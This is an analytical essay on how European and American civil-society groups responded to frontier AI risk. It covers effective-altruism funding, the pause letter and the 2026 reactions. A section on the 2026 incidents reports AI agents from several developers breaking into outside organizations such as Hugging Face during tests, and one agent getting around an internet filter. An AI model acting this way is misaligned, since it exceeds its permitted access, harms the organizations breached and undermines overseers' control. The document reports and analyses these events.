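The Future of Life Institute's connection with effective altruism is looser than critics suggest. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the institute denies any affiliation with the movement or with longtermism. A page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Future of Life Institute*, lists about $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are small sums next to Buterin's gift. The institute does work on the dangers that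 many effective altruists prioritize, so Access Now's word "aligned" would be reasonable.

The Fund's main worry, that policymakers would confuse the Future of Life Institute with civil society as a whole, doesn't depend on Musk. The Fund gives no example of this confusion, but it is plausible. According to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico article, the institute influenced some of the most controversial parts of the AI Act. The Fund also complained that the pause letter's signatories already had a voice in policy through industry or academia. By the institute's own count, they included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors.

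However, the institute is a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, and according to the same Politico account, it won arguments against Google and Microsoft. It can reasonably claim to be part of civil society, though not to speak for all of it. The Fund is also not a neutral judge, because its grantees compete with the institute for the same officials' attention.

Counting AI safety organizations as independent sources of advice raises a similar problem. The Future Society had a budget of about €2.0 million in 2023, of which €365,000 came from the Future of Life Institute, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. If both give an official the same advice, the same donor's money may have funded it. The rights groups also share funders, so officials should be just as careful about treating their advice as independent.

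Other critics of the pause letter objected to its priorities. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The institute answered that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage among its concerns and pointed to its support for the AI Act. Tallinn has also funded work outside existential risk. Fortune (2020) reported that he gave cryptocurrency to a London company for a programme on algorithmic bias, transparency and data privacy.

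### American origins

Effective altruism has British as well as American origins, so European rights groups were mistaken if they distrusted it for being American. GiveWell, which ranks charities, began in New York in 2007, and Open Philanthropy grew out of it. Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009. Its members promise a tenth of their income to charity. Oxford philosophers also did most of the work on longtermism. Tallinn is Estonian, and Buterin is a Russian-born Canadian.

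Much of the criticism is American. Mitchell and Timnit Gebru both worked for Google before they became prominent critics of AI companies. In 2024 Gebru and the American philosopher Émile Torres argued in a journal article that the race to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, through a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. Access Now's remark about eugenicist philosophies a few months later may well come from that article. European rights groups, including EDRi, have also relied on money from American fortunes for years.

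The three European texts object mainly to wealth, Silicon Valley and utilitarian method. AlgorithmWatch comes closest to objecting on national grounds when it remarks on the US administration and says it prefers work "far from Silicon Valley". Its best example of political influence is also American. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI. Loi and colleagues had to explain to European readers what the equivalent would be in the European Parliament, but gave no case of it happening there.

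The Fund finds some forms of technology wealth acceptable, since its own grantees rely heavily on Luminate. It seems to object to technology money that comes with a founder's control and an agenda the Fund doesn't share.

### Did European safety groups meet less suspicion?

If national origin mattered, PauseAI, Pour Demain and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) should have had a warmer reception than the Future of Life Institute. There is very little evidence on whether they did. None of the three critical texts mentions them, which could mean that rights groups had no complaint about them or thought them too small to discuss. PauseAI had nearly 300 members a few months after its launch, according to Khatsenkova.

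The known joint texts provide no evidence that having a European founder helps an organization gain rights groups' cooperation. Pour Demain has signed a letter with rights groups, but so have The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute. No comparable joint text with PauseAI or CeSIA has been found, though the comparison is unfair to PauseAI because it is much newer.

PauseAI's methods should have looked familiar to digital-rights campaigners. Meindertsma wanted governments to stop a technology before it spread, much as EDRi did with face recognition in public places, and he wanted an international summit to agree on the halt. EDRi may have thought his predictions were absurd, or PauseAI may never have contacted EDRi.

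The timing also limits how much distrust of the movement can explain. The rights groups settled their agenda for the AI Act by November 2021. The critical texts appeared between June 2023 and September 2025, after FTX had collapsed and the pause letter had made the institute famous. Distrust of effective altruism may have helped keep frontier risk off the agenda after that, but it is unlikely to be why the groups originally left it out.

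In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and a policy brief by Gebru and her colleagues both asked for more oversight of AI developers. They are the closest thing to a test of whether support for the same idea depended on its sponsor. AlgorithmWatch signed the brief, even though the names of AI safety researchers were also on it. Its choice could reflect a preference for the brief's sponsor, but it may have objected to the pause itself, which the brief did not request.

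A researcher could properly test the effect of this distrust at fairly low cost. They could show staff at rights groups the same proposal for testing frontier models, tell half of them that it came from the Future of Life Institute and half that it came from a European consumer group, and compare how many in each half would sign.

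## American and British groups, and reactions to the incidents of 2026

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so American rights groups bring cases under the Constitution, state laws and consumer law. If the GDPR and the habits that grew up around it were the main reason European groups gave little attention to frontier risk, American groups should have given it more.

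### The same priorities without the same law

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) mostly took the same approach. In 2020, a year before European groups complained about Clearview AI, it sued the company under an Illinois law on biometric data. A 2022 settlement barred Clearview from selling its face database to most private businesses in the United States.

In October 2024 the White House published a national-security memorandum on AI. It directed a government institute to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and it also covered how security agencies use AI on people in the United States. The ACLU's public response that month was about the agencies' use of AI, and its main complaint was that they would be left to oversee themselves. European groups had made a similar choice in late 2023, when the AI Act negotiations covered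 both subjects and the groups' joint letters were about policing.

In May 2023, the month of the extinction statement, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington published *Generating Harms*, a report on generative AI that covers harassment, data security, discrimination, labour, energy use and market power, among other topics. The AI Now Institute in New York goes further. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue that attention to hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has hidden the existing danger of armies using commercial AI models to help pick targets.

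So inherited European law cannot be the main cause. A broader legal explanation is still plausible, because American lawyers also need a client who has been harmed, and federal courts apply this requirement strictly. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their files to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because they had only faced the risk that their files would be sent. A group used to such rules has at least as much reason as noyb or Bits of Freedom to avoid working on dangers that have not yet caused harm.

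The ACLU is also some evidence against the explanations based on money and staff. It has a very large membership, whose donations it can spend as it likes, and hundreds of lawyers across its national office and state branches. It could have hired someone to follow frontier AI without asking a foundation for money. AI Now is a less useful comparison because the Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported both it and EDRi, so the two groups' agreement is not independent evidence about funders.

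### Groups that did take the subject up

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) comes from the same tradition as EPIC, which its president, Marc Rotenberg, helped found and ran for many years. On 30 March 2023 CAIDP asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT-4, which it called a risk to privacy and public safety. This was an ordinary consumer complaint of the kind privacy lawyers had filed for decades, but it concerned the most capable model of the day. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, then called on EU authorities to investigate ChatGPT. Groups that use this method can evidently take on a frontier developer, though BEUC was mostly worried about deception and manipulation of consumers.

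Three years later CAIDP endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI, several American trade unions and the campaign group Eko. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that the declaration has 34 principles, on themes including corporate accountability, keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. No comparable text joining PauseAI with the main European rights organizations is known. But the American coalition also included the conservative strategist Steve Bannon. EDRi, which named the far right among its main worries in 2025, would have found it hard to sign alongside him.

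Encode started even closer to the usual concerns of rights groups. Students founded it in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms for deciding who waits for trial in jail. In 2024 it co-sponsored a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most capable models, but the governor vetoed it.

Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged after leaving the EU, so British groups cannot be used to test the law's effect. They are more useful for showing how groups under the same law differ. Big Brother Watch campaigns against police face recognition and other state surveillance, and a search found nothing from it on catastrophic risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), which proposes regulating foundation models much as the United States regulates medicines. Developers would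 have to pass checks at several stages and prove to a regulator that a model was safe enough, and the regulator would keep monitoring it after release. Such a system could catch a model that helps with bioweapons as well as one that gives worse medical advice to women.

The Ada Lovelace Institute does research and has no clients, so it can spend months studying how another country regulates drugs. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity with its own endowment, set it up in 2018 and remains its core funder. CAIDP and Encode both date from around 2020 and worked on AI from the start, so neither had 20 years of surveillance cases to continue. A mandate to work on AI isn't enough by itself, since AlgorithmWatch has one too and chose to give frontier and catastrophic risk little attention.

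### The incidents and the pauses

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026), Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests. The article also reports that Google's Gemini had breached outside companies in May. Google said the model stopped once it detected that the companies were real. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also names Meta among the companies with such incidents.

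On 4 June, before any of this was public, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After the disclosures, developers stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September, after another agent got around an internet filter.

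These events partly test the explanation based on documented harm. An AI system had now acted against its developer's wishes, and there were victims, but they were companies. OpenAI says that its agents reached only limited private data at Hugging Face, and nobody is known to have been hurt. A group that waits for harm to identifiable people could reasonably say that this had not yet happened.

### Officials and American campaigners

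EU officials reacted within weeks. On 25 August Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that people losing control of AI was one of the most serious security risks (Cakirtekin 2026, *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control*). She pointed to the AI Act as part of the answer. On 21 September the EU, Singapore and 19 other countries called for international oversight of frontier models, citing the recent cases of AI systems going rogue.

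Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, went further than Virkkunen. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and he called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also warned that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity (Euronews, 2026, *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). He raised this danger alongside the power of the companies, which European rights organizations have complained about for years. His office exists to defend human rights law, so it is hard to argue that the law left no room for the subject.

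In the United States, the digital-rights group Fight for the Future responded on 14 September, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown. Its director, Evan Greer, says in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody can really trust "anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger. She wants strict rules that hold companies accountable for the harm they have already done and prevent future harm. The group made its name partly with campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, so its background is close to EDRi's.

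Public Citizen, an American consumer group, was just as hostile to the companies. JB Branch, who directs its work on federal AI policy, accused them of fighting regulation and then crying for help "when the dangers they helped create come knocking". He said the breaches showed what happens when companies deploy powerful agents without adequate safeguards.

Greer and Branch distrust AI companies at least as much as AlgorithmWatch does, but they didn't dismiss the risk. In April, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism read the executives' warnings as a strategy. Five months later, Greer read a new round of warnings as a confession, though she had more evidence because the Hugging Face attack had happened in between. Distrust seems to affect whom a group blames and which remedies it wants much more than whether it believes in the danger.

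### The call for a moratorium

The clearest shift among rights groups came on 29 September, when civil-society organizations called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). IFEX is an international free-expression network. The signatories say they work on digital rights, labour rights, racial justice, gender justice and civil liberties, among other subjects.

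They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause "severe or widespread harm to humans". Governments should halt the development, financing and sale of such models and start negotiating a binding treaty. Companies should stop at once, and investors should pause their money. The conditions for lifting the moratorium include:

- independent certification before release, with working ways to contain a model and shut it down
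- disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests
- human-rights and environmental checks, backed by civil and criminal liability for executives
- a ban on systems that nobody can reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than people can contain it

The first and last of these could have come from PauseAI. The third is the due diligence that two Amnesty staff members had asked for in June 2023, with criminal penalties added. None of the eleven European texts in the earlier word count used the word "existential", but this statement refers both to an "existential threat to humanity" and, in the next sentence, to mass fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs.

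They also treat the companies' calls to slow down as a "significant admission". Their statement opens with this point rather than the attack on Hugging Face, as does Fight for the Future's. The moratorium call came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure but only about two and a half weeks after the executives' appeals, so the warnings may have moved these groups more than the incidents did. That would count against the documented-harm explanation, and against the view that rights groups automatically discount what AI executives tell them. But the drafters may also have started in August and put the newest event first.

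The coalition was fairly small. The figure in the title of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* includes both organizations and individuals. Far more had signed the letter against the Digital Omnibus and the statement on AI in warfare. The next day the centre, an international human-rights group based in London, published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. Hardly any European rights organization would have published such a headline in 2023.

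It could not be confirmed whether EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty, CDT Europe or BEUC signed. The text links to Access Now's page on AI in warfare as an example of earlier warnings, so some of the drafters had probably worked on that campaign, but the link does not show that Access Now signed. If it did, its position had changed a great deal since its 2024 article, in which it dismissed such risks as science fiction.

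### What the European organizations published

A search of news coverage and these six organizations' own sites found no statement by any of them on the incidents or the pauses. The search covered the months after 21 July and returned results as late as 10 November 2026. The table adds two other European groups for which the search did find something.

| Organization | Latest relevant text found | Date | Reaction to the incidents |
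|---|---|---|---|
| EDRi | Joint demands for a "just and flourishing" digital Europe | 23 June 2026 | None found |
| Access Now | Joint statement on AI in warfare | 17 June 2026 | None found |
| AlgorithmWatch | Article on existential risk as an industry strategy | April 2026 | None found |
| Amnesty International | Joint statement on AI and children | 6 July 2026 | None found |
| CDT Europe | Comments on the Code of Practice | 2025 | None found |
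| BEUC | Call to investigate ChatGPT | March 2023 | None found |
| noyb | Campaign against changes to the GDPR | September 2026 | Continued its existing work |
| Privacy International | Analysis of the incidents | 7 October 2026 | Took up the subject |

The lack of statements in the search results is only weak evidence that the six groups said nothing. The newest item on the copies of EDRi's pages that the search returned is from 23 June, before OpenAI's disclosure, so a statement in August would probably not appear there. Staff may also have spoken in interviews, at conferences or in a member's newsletter. The search does suggest that none of the six groups made a statement prominent enough to get much coverage.

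In February 2025, just before the Paris summit, Amnesty joined the French human-rights league LDH and others in a *Le Monde* article that called possible existential risks "a distraction". European Civic Forum's *AI as it is being developed is fuelling a global system* (2025) reproduces the article. Amnesty's two American authors had been more open to the subject in June 2023. By July 2026 Amnesty was supporting ten measures to make AI safe for children, in a statement that 5Rights Foundation coordinated and Save the Children announced two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. A new text from Amnesty on loss of control would therefore be a real change of position, but Amnesty has sections in dozens of countries, and they don't always agree.

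noyb, the Austrian group behind many GDPR complaints, shows what else was happening in those weeks. In September it was fighting an amendment to the Digital Omnibus that would let companies use personal data to develop AI on the basis of "legitimate interest", and member states were due to give their opinions within days. Its founder, Max Schrems, called this the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Irish Times mentions the rogue agents in the same article, but the connection is the newspaper's. Schrems didn't need the incidents for his argument, and a campaigner with a vote that week will usually work on the vote.

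Privacy International, a London group that belongs to EDRi, did take up the incidents. Its analysis, *When AI agents act outside their remit*, argues that the attack was not an isolated failure, citing similar cases at other companies and in British government tests. It asks what such agents mean for the security of people's data and who should answer for them. Under British law, breaking into a computer is a crime only if the person does it on purpose and knows that the access is unauthorized. It seems that no one at OpenAI intended the break-in. Privacy International is thus applying a privacy group's methods, which start from a breach, the data exposed and the question of who is responsible, to a problem AI safety organizations had warned about for years. These inherited methods, which it had also used in its 2021 complaint about Clearview, clearly didn't prevent it from taking up the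 problem, but they may have delayed it until there was a breach to write about.

Smaller groups also approached AI risk through their usual subjects. Blueprint for Free Speech, which supports whistleblowers, wrote about an AI researcher who had resigned over the danger and about insiders who wanted treaties and licences for superintelligence (*Out of control*). DataEthics.eu, a Danish group, published a calmer commentary. The group accepted that the structural risk was real but thought OpenAI and Hugging Face had dealt with the aftermath responsibly.

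### How much a few months can show

EDRi's strategy runs to 2030 and took months to write, so a rewrite by November was unlikely. Little policy work happens in Brussels in August, and the Omnibus took up September. The lack of a programme on frontier AI therefore means very little so far.

The lack of a statement is slightly more significant, because a short press release takes one person an afternoon. In November 2023 Amnesty responded to the French, German and Italian paper on foundation models within two weeks, and Fight for the Future responded within days of the executives' remarks. If the six organizations did publish nothing, it is more likely that they saw the subject as someone else's or could not agree on a position than that they were still planning.

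In June 2026 EDRi was advertising a one-year post for a senior policy advisor on "AI, digitalisation and power". The title, written before the incidents, fits EDRi's existing concern about the dominance of tech companies better than it fits the testing of dangerous models. The new advisor's work will still be better evidence of EDRi's priorities than anything it could have said in August, because it will show how the office uses extra staff after the danger has been documented.

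The wider field remained divided that autumn. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compares four open letters on AI from July to October. One was by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, two were on independent testing of models, and one was on human rights, with 84 signatories, mostly from outside Europe and North America. All four responded at least partly to the speed of AI development and called for independent oversight. Yet by his account, few people signed more than one, and the organizers had worked separately. Pielemeier heads the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind the human-rights letter, so he has some interest in finding that the field needs more coordination, but overlapping signatures are easy to count.
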